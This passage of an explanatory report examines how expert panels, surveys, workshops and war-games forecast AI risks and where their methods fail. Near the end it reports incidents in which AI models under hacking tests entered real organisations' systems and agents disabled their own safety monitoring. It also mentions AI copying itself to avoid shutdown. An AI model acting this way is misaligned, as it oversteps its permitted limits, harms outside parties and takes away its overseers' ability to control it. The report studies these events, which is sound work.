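Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, known by 2030, would do most to change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of a typical pair's gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. The institute notes that a much better crux may not exist, because people who expected one answer to settle the matter would probably disagree less already.

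The gap between the two groups depended heavily on the question. The concerned group's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 was more than 160 times higher than the skeptics'. The last row of the table covers a thousand years and counts a large fall in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. On that question, the concerned group's estimate was only a third higher. The skeptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045. Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing. The organisers chose the participants because they disagreed, so the figures can't show what experts in general believe.

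### The Delphi study of 24 risks

A Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, a team led from MIT and the University of Queensland, produced some of the most alarming figures of any structured panel. The study ran three monthly rounds from September to November 2025 and came out in June 2026. It had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round.

Experts rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems' lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they thought it would get over five years. They did this once assuming governments and companies carried on as usual and once assuming "pragmatic" safeguards. Between rounds, they saw charts of everyone's answers and the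 reasons people had given. The survey filled in their previous answers, which saved time but may have discouraged them from reconsidering.

The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 preset risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if things carried on as usual. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for cyberattacks and weapons. With pragmatic safeguards, the average estimates for both fell to about 12%, and no risk fell below 5%. The experts decided for themselves which safeguards counted as pragmatic, so they may have had different policies in mind.

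Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability that at least one of the 18 risks would lead to catastrophe, and they warn readers not to infer it. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, that probability would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. But the categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon, so one disaster could make several forecasts come true. If the overlap were complete, the combined probability would be only 21.5%, the largest single figure.

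The panel may also have been more worried than AI experts in general. Some members had nominated themselves, and of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, only 163 completed the survey. People who think AI is dangerous have more reason to complete a long questionnaire about its dangers. Members also judged the risks they had chosen to specialise in. The team acknowledges both problems, and adds that its experts had no record of accurate forecasting.

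### How much depends on the word "catastrophe"?

Experts in LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, gave far lower probabilities of catastrophe than the Delphi panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* puts the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. At first sight, the two groups seem to disagree sharply.

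But they were answering different questions. LEAP defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population, about 800 million people, within five years. Saeri and colleagues set the threshold at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of civilisation, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

LEAP also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it did happen, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 15% chance by 2031.

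| Panel | What counts | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, dangerous capabilities only | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm | Late 2030 | 21.5% |
| LEAP, any AI-driven event | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2031 | About 15% |
| LEAP, any AI-related catastrophe, rapid progress | More than 10% of the world's population dies within five years | 2030 | 1% |
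| LEAP, any AI-related catastrophe, slow progress | More than 10% of the world's population dies within five years | 2030 | 0.08% |

The same panel's estimate therefore rises from 1% or less to about 15% when the definition changes, close to the Delphi figures. Different definitions seem to explain most but not all of the gap. LEAP's 15% covers every kind of AI-driven event, including disasters that kill only 50 people, yet is still lower than the Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities alone.

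Several other differences could account for the rest. The Delphi figures include intangible harms, which LEAP's question left out. They are also means, which a few very high answers can raise, whereas LEAP's are medians. And LEAP's question was about a single event, while Delphi experts may have added up losses over five years, which would make $100 billion much easier to reach. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, and five years at that rate would come to nearly $105 billion. Only losses caused by AI should count, but an expert on fraud could still reach the "catastrophic" level by adding up many ordinary frauds.

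MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi team's public summary, argues that most risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. The frameworks cited in the full study include American guidelines on dam safety, which are mainly about deaths. A 10% chance of a million deaths would be intolerable by such standards. A 10% chance of losing $100 billion is also serious but calls for a different standard. The published figures don't show which of these outcomes the experts had in mind, and what governments should do with the results depends on which it was.

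Even a precisely defined forecast can be misread. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. This did not count because Anthropic had already released them. Anyone who thinks the forecast covers government intervention in general will conclude that it has already come true.

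### Percentages or odds?

The answer format can matter even more than the definition. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a critic's post about a disputed LEAP question, also cites a survey the institute published in 2023. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents gave a percentage. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

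It isn't obvious which answer is better. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 1% because it feels like the smallest ordinary percentage, even though they mean something far lower. But a list of rare accidents may suggest that the answer should be tiny. The second version changed the format and added the examples, so the comparison can't separate their effects. In a reply to the post, one of LEAP's authors described this as a problem of measuring low probabilities, distinct from the general effect of wording, and said LEAP was running its own tests of question framing.

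The Delphi format could have a similar effect. An expert who works in whole percentage points can't give catastrophe a probability between zero and 1%. An expert with no idea what would happen might divide the points equally among the five levels, which would give catastrophe 20%, about the same as the panel's highest averages. The experts clearly didn't just split the points equally, because their answers varied from risk to risk, but the format may still have pulled low estimates upwards. Organisers could test this by randomly giving half the panel a different format and publishing both sets of results.

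Even the ranking of the risks depended on the question. The Delphi experts rated how severe the risks were and also chose the three that concerned them most. People's overreliance on AI ranked eighth of the 24 risks for concern and twentieth for severity. The two questions also had different respondents, since every expert could choose from the whole list but only those who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity.

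### A small panel on malware

Smaller panels can look more closely at how experts reach their numbers. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, used the IDEA protocol to estimate how much AI helps criminals create malware. They invited 20 cybersecurity experts to a two-hour online workshop. Eleven accepted, nine attended and seven answered every question. The team later excluded two people for misreading the question, which left five complete sets of answers.

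The experts looked at five tasks from Cybench, a collection of hacking puzzles. The fastest human team had taken seven minutes to solve the easiest and five and a half hours to solve the hardest. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest one an AI model could solve, and estimated the chance that a criminal group using that model would succeed in creating malware. The organisers told them that the chance without AI was 25%, an estimate from professional forecasters in another study. The experts had seven and a half minutes per task to read and answer privately, five minutes to discuss it in one of two groups, and two and a half minutes to revise their answers.

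The experts put the chance of success at 30% to 35% with the models available at the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. The second range is wide largely because the groups disagreed. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that can solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B reasoned that a puzzle is a tidy, isolated problem, while writing real malware involves many messy problems at once.

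The published answers show what happened on the fourth task:

| | First answers | Average | Revised answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 52% | 60%, 55%, 60% | 58% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 34% | 33%, 33% | 33% |

Each group came closer to agreement, while the gap between the groups grew from 18 percentage points to 25. Navajas and colleagues saw the same pattern in their much larger experiment on debates. In this exercise, the gap narrowed slightly on the second and third tasks, and five people are too few to show a general tendency. But if the organisers had run only one group, they would have seen close agreement on about 58% or about 33%, depending on the group.

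Discussion also seems to have helped. On the easiest task, one member of Group B first answered 75%, far above everyone else, then revised this to 30%. But the two exclusions show that discussion didn't catch every misunderstanding. Experts also asked how well defended the target was, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or only once. Two experts who assumed different levels of defence could give very different answers without disagreeing about AI. Some participants added that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty had encouraged them to raise their estimate each time. An organiser could avoid this by randomising the order.

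### From one step to a whole attack

Creating malware is only one step in an attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine complete types of attack. Each model estimates the expected harm per year by multiplying four factors:

Expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

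In a hypothetical example, 50 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 4% chance of success, and each success does $2 million of damage, so the expected harm is $40 million a year. If AI increased all four factors by just 20%, the harm would roughly double, to about $83 million. Errors multiply too, so a panel that estimated every factor at twice its true value would overestimate the harm 16-fold.

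To track this uncertainty, the team asked for a range as well as a best estimate for each factor. They then drew values from the ranges many times and multiplied them to get a distribution of possible totals. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the nine models, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Language models playing the part of experts supplied the estimates for the other eight.

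The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. They also disagreed more as the AI capabilities they had to imagine became more advanced, so their estimates were least certain for the systems a developer would most want to know about.

In seven of the nine risk models, the AI systems available at the time increased the expected harm. The team advises against using the exact figures to make decisions, and publishes them mainly so that other experts can see which number they disagree with. This is an advantage over a single probability of catastrophe, because someone who thinks the total is too high can dispute a specific estimate, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, and look for data on it.

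Some forecasts of cybercrime losses can soon be compared with data, but they may still be difficult to score. In LEAP's ninth wave, experts forecast the losses from cyber-enabled crime that the FBI will report for 2026. The median forecast was $25 billion if AI progress is slow through 2030 and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI's figure will show which forecast was closer, but it won't be clear until 2030 which one should be scored, because that depends on how fast AI has progressed by then.

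## What have open workshops found about frontier AI?

Unlike most structured panels on AI, open workshops let experts name the hazards themselves, and some have produced long lists. Many of those hazards had already been described in print, though, and the published records rarely show who thought of the others.

### What did experts raise when they could choose?

In February 2017, 36 people met in Oxford to discuss how people might use AI to do harm. They included specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) describes the workshop, which opened with talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics that focused on neglected risks. Small groups then discussed possible attacks and, in a second session, possible defences. Some participants returned the next day and voted on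 which defences seemed useful and practical.

The resulting report covers attacks on computers, physical attacks and political manipulation. It warns, for example, that AI could automate hacking, imitate people's voices, control swarms of thousands of tiny drones and help produce targeted propaganda. It considers only deliberate harm, using technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, so it leaves out accidents, mass unemployment and races in which developers neglect safety.

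The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, held a broader discussion in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nine of its staff met 11 outside experts, mainly from AI companies and institutes that work on long-term risks. According to the OECD summary, they discussed future AI milestones, the risks these could bring and what governments should do. The summary lists seven developments that could cause serious harm, including AI in weapons, mass manipulation, job losses and overreliance on AI. A less familiar one was that AI-written text and translations could fill the internet, so that later systems would learn from worse data and produce worse text. The experts also expected AI agents to start acting online on people's behalf, and warned that the agents might not do what their users intended.

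The following year, the OECD asked a larger expert group to rate 131 items, 43 of them risks, for their importance and for how much governments could do about them. Staff then developed scenarios using the items that ranked in the top fifth for importance and the top half for what governments could do. This step would have excluded a serious hazard that governments seemed powerless to prevent. The OECD also reports that some of the experts warned that people favour what they already know.

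In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, held a workshop on a narrower topic, the effects of AI systems doing more of the research that improves AI. People from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society met privately for a day and a half. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes two main worries from the workshop. People might oversee the research less closely, which could let AI agents with unwanted goals use it for their own ends. Progress might also accelerate in secret inside a company, and outsiders might not notice until the effects were large.

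Participants disagreed widely about how likely this was, and each side could explain away evidence against its view. Those who expect slow progress can say that AI has automated only the easy tasks, while those who expect fast progress can blame a model's failures on poor software tools. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not resolve the disagreement, which is relevant to organisers considering paying for another round of forecasts.

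### What does role-play add?

Players in a role-play can discover a hazard while pursuing another aim. In Intelligence Rising, two teams play governments and two play technology companies, all competing to develop advanced AI. Each turn, a team invents up to two policy actions and decides how to divide its research effort. It can keep its choices secret, and a facilitator decides what happens. An early description of the game, *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), gives its aims as exploring plausible futures, educating people and finding gaps in research.

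*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, from groups such as AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university courses. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

Theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events. Companies often promised governments that they would put safety first, then neglected it. Races tended to split the players into national blocs, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Experts listing what an AI system could do wrong might miss the risk of military conflict, because it comes from how governments react to one another.

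The game's rules also shaped these stories. Its designers fixed the path of technical progress and wrote a set of "concerns" about AI in advance. The three facilitators, who helped create the game and co-wrote the paper, acknowledge that they pushed the stories in particular directions. A recurring storyline may therefore reflect the designers' expectations as much as the players' judgment.

In other exercises, the organisers write the main hazard themselves. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions that RAND ran from spring 2025, with 50 participants in all. Current and former officials and policy analysts played the US president's senior security advisers after a fictional cyberattack that killed 26 people. In the second half, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried it out.

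The players didn't come up with the idea of rogue agents, but they did find a problem with responding to the attack. They wanted to prepare for a conflict with China if it was responsible, but they needed China's help to contain an AI if the AI was responsible. They couldn't easily do both, so blaming the wrong one could be disastrous.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a different problem from exercises in which 15 to 20 senior officials in each of three countries played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using an AI model that the government had publicly backed and funded. Restricting the model would have meant admitting a mistake, and the officials had only the developer's word on how dangerous the model was. Role-plays like these seem better suited to finding ways a response could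 fail than to finding new ways AI could cause harm.

### Were any of the hazards new?

Many of the risks these workshops reported were clearly not new. Brundage and colleagues cite a 2016 demonstration of automated scam messages on Twitter and a 2013 paper on images altered to fool AI systems. They present their report as the first comprehensive analysis of malicious use and don't claim to have discovered each threat. Toner and colleagues credit earlier work with both of their main worries, and trace the idea of an "intelligence explosion" to the computer scientist I. J. Good in 1964.

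The OECD's warning about polluted data had a precedent. In 2011 Ashish Venugopal and colleagues at Google published a way to watermark machine translations, so that the company could recognise its own output when it collected training data from the web. It is unclear from the summary whether the experts knew of this work or reached the idea independently.

Reviewers can use the AI Risk Repository as a rough check of whether a hazard raised at a workshop was new. The repository is a database of 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026, *The AI risk repository*). Reviewers can search it for the earliest framework that mentions the hazard. A match shows that the hazard wasn't new only if the framework is older than the workshop. The team first published the database in 2024, after the Oxford and OECD meetings, so a match may come from a document that repeats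 what a workshop said.

Failing to find a match is also weak evidence that a hazard is new, because the database collects classifications of risk and can miss a hazard that has appeared only in a technical paper or a news story. The team keeps adding documents, so a hazard with no match one month may have one the next. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced nine more frameworks and about 200 more risk categories.

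The comparison has to use the database's individual entries, because almost anything fits one of its 24 broad categories. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the database, found that 48% of the 65 documents then included covered AI systems whose goals conflict with people's, but only 5% covered risks from several AI systems interacting. Even people who set out to classify AI risks left many out. The average document covered eight of the 24 categories, and none covered them all.

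### Who thought of what?

The Oxford and OECD meetings followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This lets employees of AI companies speak more freely. It also means readers can't tell whether a warning about nuclear plants came from an engineer or from someone with no experience of them.

A workshop report may also contain ideas that nobody raised at the workshop. The Oxford report has 26 authors, ten of whom aren't on the list of participants. The authors drew on notes from the meeting, their own research before and after it, and comments from outside experts. They also say they couldn't capture all the participants' perspectives, but readers can't tell what is missing.

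The OECD summary mostly reports what "experts" agreed on or warned about, so a worry that one person raised and ten rejected could be missing or could appear as the whole group's view. RAND's notetakers recorded needs that players stated and needs that were only implied in the discussion, so some of the findings are the analysts' inferences.

The records of Intelligence Rising are even sparser. Facilitators filled in a form after only 17 of the 43 games. They used it to describe the main events and rate 11 preset themes, so an unexpected hazard would be recorded only if the facilitator thought to include it in the description. For most of the other games, the facilitators had to rely largely on memory.

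Some people also took part in more than one of these exercises. Four of the OECD's 11 outside experts had attended the Oxford workshop, and one of them, Helen Toner, later co-wrote the CSET report. Shahar Avin co-chaired the Oxford workshop and facilitated 20 of the Intelligence Rising games. So a hazard that appears in three of these reports may reflect the opinion of only one group.

Fröhling and colleagues kept better records in their study of speculative uses of AI, separating the risks that people had identified from those that AI had generated. They had 120 other experts rate 89 of the human-identified risks for qualities such as novelty and specificity. These ratings still depend on what the raters have read, but the people who proposed the risks weren't judging their own originality.

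### Did anyone foresee the incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI companies disclosed two kinds of incident that can be compared with these earlier lists. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models being tested for hacking ability entered other organisations' real systems. Anthropic later found a fourth case. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

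The other kind concerns monitoring. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, as ABC News reported that month in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. In a separate statement about agents that work for long periods, OpenAI says it has tried to make them less likely to take unwanted actions without permission while pursuing a user's goal.

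The table shows the closest warning from each exercise.

| Exercise | Models entering real systems during tests | Agents weakening monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2017 | AI-automated hacking by people who mean harm | None, since accidents were outside its scope |
| Intelligence Rising, 2020–24 | Frequent hacking by governments and companies | None among the recurring storylines |
| OECD, 2022 | Agents on the internet that don't do what users intend | The same general warning |
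| RAND, 2025 | AI agents attacking real systems on their own, in a scenario the organisers wrote | None among the main findings |
| CSET, 2025 | AI agents with unwanted goals | People overseeing AI research less closely, which such agents could exploit |

RAND's scenario came closest to the first kind of incident, because AI agents attacked real systems without a human attacker. But those agents spread around the world and seized factories, while each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single copy of a model trying to complete the exercise it had been given. The CSET workshop came closest to the second kind, but its participants worried about agents with goals of their own, whereas OpenAI's agents seem to have misjudged what their instructions allowed.

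None of these warnings described harm starting in a safety test. Brundage and colleagues even recommended exercises in which testers use AI to attack computer systems. Their open questions about these exercises included who should run them and how to keep the methods from criminals, but not how to keep an AI system under test away from real targets.

Anthropic's own staff missed this too. The company says its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the incidents because it had never tried an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the systems were real and had no permitted solution. It also says the incidents weren't a new kind of misalignment, since it had already reported milder forms of the same behaviour. But nobody had worked out how that behaviour could cause harm in a test.

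A warning that a model might reach the internet by mistake and treat a real company as part of the exercise would have given a tester reason to check the connection and state which systems were off limits. A warning that AI agents may ignore their users' intentions is too general for a tester to do much with. The Delphi panel's ratings couldn't have supplied the missing detail either, because Saeri and colleagues asked about the Repository's 24 broad categories.

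### How much credit does a match deserve?

Once an incident has happened, it is easy to find an earlier warning that matches it. The Repository's category for AI systems whose goals conflict with people's could cover both kinds of incident, along with many others. Suppose a broad warning is certain to match some incident within five years if the people who gave it understood the danger, and has a 95% chance of matching one if they didn't. A match is then weak evidence that they understood the danger, because it is only about 1.05 times as likely if they did. If a specific warning has a 20% chance of a match if they understood the danger and a 2% chance if they didn't, a match is stronger evidence, because it is ten times as likely if they did.

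However, a long list of warnings can produce specific matches by luck. If a workshop issues 100 specific warnings, each with an independent 2% chance of a lucky match, the chance of at least one is about 87%. Reviewers should therefore look at the whole list, including the warnings that matched nothing.

In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that criminals had used an AI-generated voice to trick a British energy company into paying them €220,000, much as the Oxford report had warned. The report also warned of attacks by swarms of thousands of tiny drones, but none is known to have happened within its five-year horizon. The drone warning may still have been reasonable, but people who prepare for one danger have less time for the others.

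Reviewers also have to decide what counts as a match. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, in which one of its models took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a warning about badly configured tests would not match this incident, but a warning about testing hacking skills with any internet connection would. Reviewers should set the rules for a match before they look at the incidents, because knowing what happened will tempt them to read warnings generously.

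## What do experts add when they leave the script?

Experts in structured panels also use discussion and comment boxes to offer things they weren't asked for, which this section calls off-script contributions. They may correct a misreading, object to the question, point out another hazard or another way harm could happen, or record a dissent. The examples below are single cases, and people tend to remember such cases because the remark mattered, so they can't show how often going off script helps.

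### Correcting a misreading

Participants in the Great Barrier Reef study estimated the average number of crown-of-thorns starfish that monitoring staff would count on a certain reef per two-minute tow behind a boat. One answered 60. The organisers had checked the forms for slips such as numbers in the wrong boxes, but this answer got through.

Hemming and colleagues print some of the discussion that followed, in which the facilitator asked people with very high or very low answers to explain them. One participant replied that the count in 2015 had been only 0.05 and was unlikely to rise more than tenfold. The next day, the participant who had written 60 said it was a mistake and changed it to 0.6. This participant mentioned in the explanation that coral covered about 40% of the reef, and so may have been thinking in percentages.

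The true figure was 0.14, so even the corrected answer of 0.6 was about four times too high. But in a group of eight, an answer of 60 adds 7.5 to the average, while 0.6 adds less than 0.08. An outbreak officially begins at 0.22, so the mistake alone could have made a healthy reef appear to have an outbreak.

Another participant had mistakenly placed the reef nearer to Innisfail than to Townsville. After checking, they lowered their guess to 4, which was still far too high. Correcting a misreading removes one source of error, but the expert may have others.

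### Objecting to the question

The 24 risks in the 2025 Delphi study included harm to AI systems themselves, but the severity scale did not cover such harm. Experts objected to this omission in their free-text responses.

One expert's comment shows how the study's scale, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), could obscure an unlikely but extreme harm. The expert was almost certain that the harm from this risk would be negligible, but saw a tiny chance of suffering many orders of magnitude worse than all the suffering factory farming has caused so far. Suppose the chance is one in a million and the harm would be a billion times the threshold for a catastrophe. The expected harm is then a thousand times that threshold, but the expert's average rating, weighted by probability, would be 1.000004.

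Saeri and colleagues left the item out of their main figures and warned readers that its low ratings don't mean experts think it unimportant. The comments also showed that experts disagreed about what they were assigning responsibility for, since some were thinking of harm to AI systems and others of harm to people. The ratings looked ordinary, so without the free-text comments the team would have had little reason to distrust them. However, the team still included the item in the paper's statement that all 24 risks have more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

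An objection raised before the survey can still change the scale. Saeri and colleagues had six experts think aloud while trying out the scale, and the experts objected that $10 billion was too low a threshold for a catastrophic loss. The team raised it to $100 billion, but the level below still ends at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level.

### A vote share or a probability?

The best-documented objection came from outside the panel and concerned how *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), published in November 2025, reported a forecast. The organisers had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the paper reported as the average expert's probability of rapid progress.

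The experts had written more than 460,000 words explaining their forecasts, but it was a reader, Yarrow Bouchard, who raised the problem. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard compares the question to an election forecast. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may put the candidate's chance of winning at 70% or 90%, but almost certainly not at 55%.

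A blogger called titotal then worked through the arithmetic and persuaded the institute to correct the report. Let p be an expert's probability of rapid progress. Let a be the share of panelists who will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and b the share who will choose it anyway if it isn't. The share the expert should expect is:

Expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose, with numbers adapted from titotal, that an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance and thinks the share will be 90% if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. The organisers scored answers by squared error, which makes 36% the best answer, but under absolute error it would be 20%, the share in the more likely case.

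The same problem arises in reverse. The three imaginary experts below all answer 23%, but they disagree completely about AI.

| Expert | Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it if progress isn't rapid | Expert's own probability of rapid progress | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the panel completely | 100% | 0% | 23% | 23% |
| Thinks panelists are easily impressed | 90% | 20% | 4% | 23% |
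| Thinks panelists are hard to impress | 40% | 5% | 51% | 23% |

The share equals the probability only for the first expert, who thinks the panel will be unanimous and right. That assumption would be fair for a question like whether a volcano had erupted, but it is a poor one for AI progress, because people disagree even about how far it has already come. One of the report's authors mentioned people who thought the slow scenario had already come true, while Bouchard put the chance of reaching it by the end of 2030 below 1 in 1,000.

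The institute asked for forecasts of the panel's votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Nobody could then score a forecast of progress itself, but anyone can count votes. The institute also trusts the panel as a whole more than any single member. Ezra Karger, one of the authors, gave the example of Bob, a stubborn panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Bob can still give a useful forecast if the institute asks him what his colleagues will say.

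These are good reasons to ask about votes, but they don't justify reporting the answer as a probability of rapid progress. A single question can't show whether an expert doubts that progress will be rapid or doubts the panel's judgment. titotal suggests also asking directly for the probability, even though nobody can score that answer.

By 2 December 2025, the report said that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". Karger thought the error didn't greatly affect the report's main findings, and titotal accepted that it didn't invalidate the rest. But new wording can't show what panelists meant by their answers. The question and its scenarios were three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it.

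The Forecasting Research Institute asked a clearer question in spring 2026: what is the probability that, before 2100, more than half of panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists? The median expert answer was 80%. This is a real probability, but it still combines a forecast about AI with a forecast about the panel.

### Adding a hazard or a causal path

Some of the Delphi experts used the item on AI welfare to describe the danger of people wrongly treating AI systems as conscious. One thought this far more likely than the systems being conscious. People might then trust the systems' advice too much, grow attached to them, or let them take the blame for decisions. Another expected bad decisions based on this kind of confusion to do some harm soon, and thought catastrophic ones reasonably likely in the 2030s, mostly after the study's five-year period.

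This hazard was only partly new to the list, which already included people treating AI systems as human and depending on them. The comments added that a false belief about consciousness could affect decisions about rights and responsibility. In another comment, an expert connected two listed risks, fearing that people could lose control of important decisions because they had come to depend on millions of interacting AI agents that nobody could safely switch off. Saeri and colleagues published these remarks, but their survey had no step in which other experts could estimate how likely an added scenario was.

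In volcanology, a new path can become a new branch of the event tree. Documented examples of a discussion adding a branch are hard to find, but the made-up tree described earlier can show the effect. In that tree, there was a 3.6% chance that a lava dome would keep growing, collapse and send a pyroclastic flow towards inhabited areas, and a 40% chance that the dome would stop growing. Suppose someone points out that heavy rain could also bring down a dome that has stopped growing. If rain has a 10% chance of causing a collapse, and the flow again has a 20% chance of heading for inhabited areas, the new branch adds 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.8%, and the total rises to 4.4%. Without that branch, the experts' estimate would have been too low by nearly a fifth, however well they had judged the original three steps.

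### Recording a dissent

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Most judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed, and the estimate included its objection.

The bureau thought the evidence fell short of a convincing case that Iraq was making a coordinated effort to get nuclear weapons. It doubted that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, and it found reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa highly dubious. It also declined to predict when Iraq might have a weapon, because it saw no programme on which to base a prediction. After the invasion, American inspectors concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart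 it.

Many structured protocols would have lost this dissent. Suppose an organiser asks six agencies what year Iraq will have a weapon. Five say 2008, and the sixth leaves the answer blank because it doubts there is a programme. The average is 2008, the same as if all six had agreed.

Printing the dissent did not change the estimate's main conclusion, though, and the public version released that month omitted the bureau's name and its reasons. The bureau also wrongly agreed with the other agencies that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Officials reading the estimate in 2002 had to weigh the bureau's reasons, because they couldn't tell from the disagreement alone who was right.

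If the organisers publish the comments, a written survey can also preserve the reasoning behind a dissent, which an average rating leaves out. One Delphi expert gave a low rating to AI systems' lack of transparency because its harms would come through other risks on the list. If that is right, rating it separately counts the same harm twice.

### What does going off script cost?

Off-script remarks take time. SaferAI's malware workshop allowed five minutes of discussion per task, so a two-minute digression would have used 40% of it.

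Talkative people also get more than their share of attention, although in the experiments on online discussion they were hardly more accurate than quiet ones. Written comments only partly solve this problem. In LEAP's first three surveys, 47% of superforecasters' explanations were longer than 100 words, compared with 25% of experts', so readers will tend to get a fuller account of the superforecasters' reasoning.

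A vivid but irrelevant story can mislead people. One Delphi expert argued that opaque AI had already killed people and gave the Boeing plane crashes as an example. The software involved in the two 737 MAX crashes followed fixed rules and acted on faulty sensor readings, so it wasn't the kind of opaque AI system the item was about. The Delphi team showed experts one another's comments between rounds, which can spread mistakes like this one along with good evidence.

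Finally, experts who reinterpret a question may give answers that nobody can compare. Suppose every LEAP panelist gives rapid progress a 15% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. Half misread the question as asking for the chance of rapid progress and answer 15%, while the other half forecast the vote, as the question asks, and answer 30.5%. The average is about 23%, which is neither the panel's probability of rapid progress nor its forecast of the vote, and the panelists seem to disagree even though they hold identical views.

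Discussion can create the same problem if only some experts hear a clarification. The reef study's groups talked separately, so the facilitator put clarifications into the written feedback.

### How often do such remarks help?

Nobody seems to have measured this directly. The reef study comes closest. Hemming and colleagues checked every revision against the truth and found that about two thirds of people's changes to their best estimates were improvements (95% confidence interval 55% to 79%). But the study can't separate the effect of a colleague's remark from the effect of seeing a graph of everyone's answers or simply having second thoughts.

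Objections, new hazards and most dissents have no such score, because they often don't move an estimate towards a known answer. To find out how often they help, researchers would need a complete log of experts' remarks, including those that led nowhere, and reviewers who judged the value of each remark without knowing how events turned out.

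## How can one exercise use both formats, and what can language models do?

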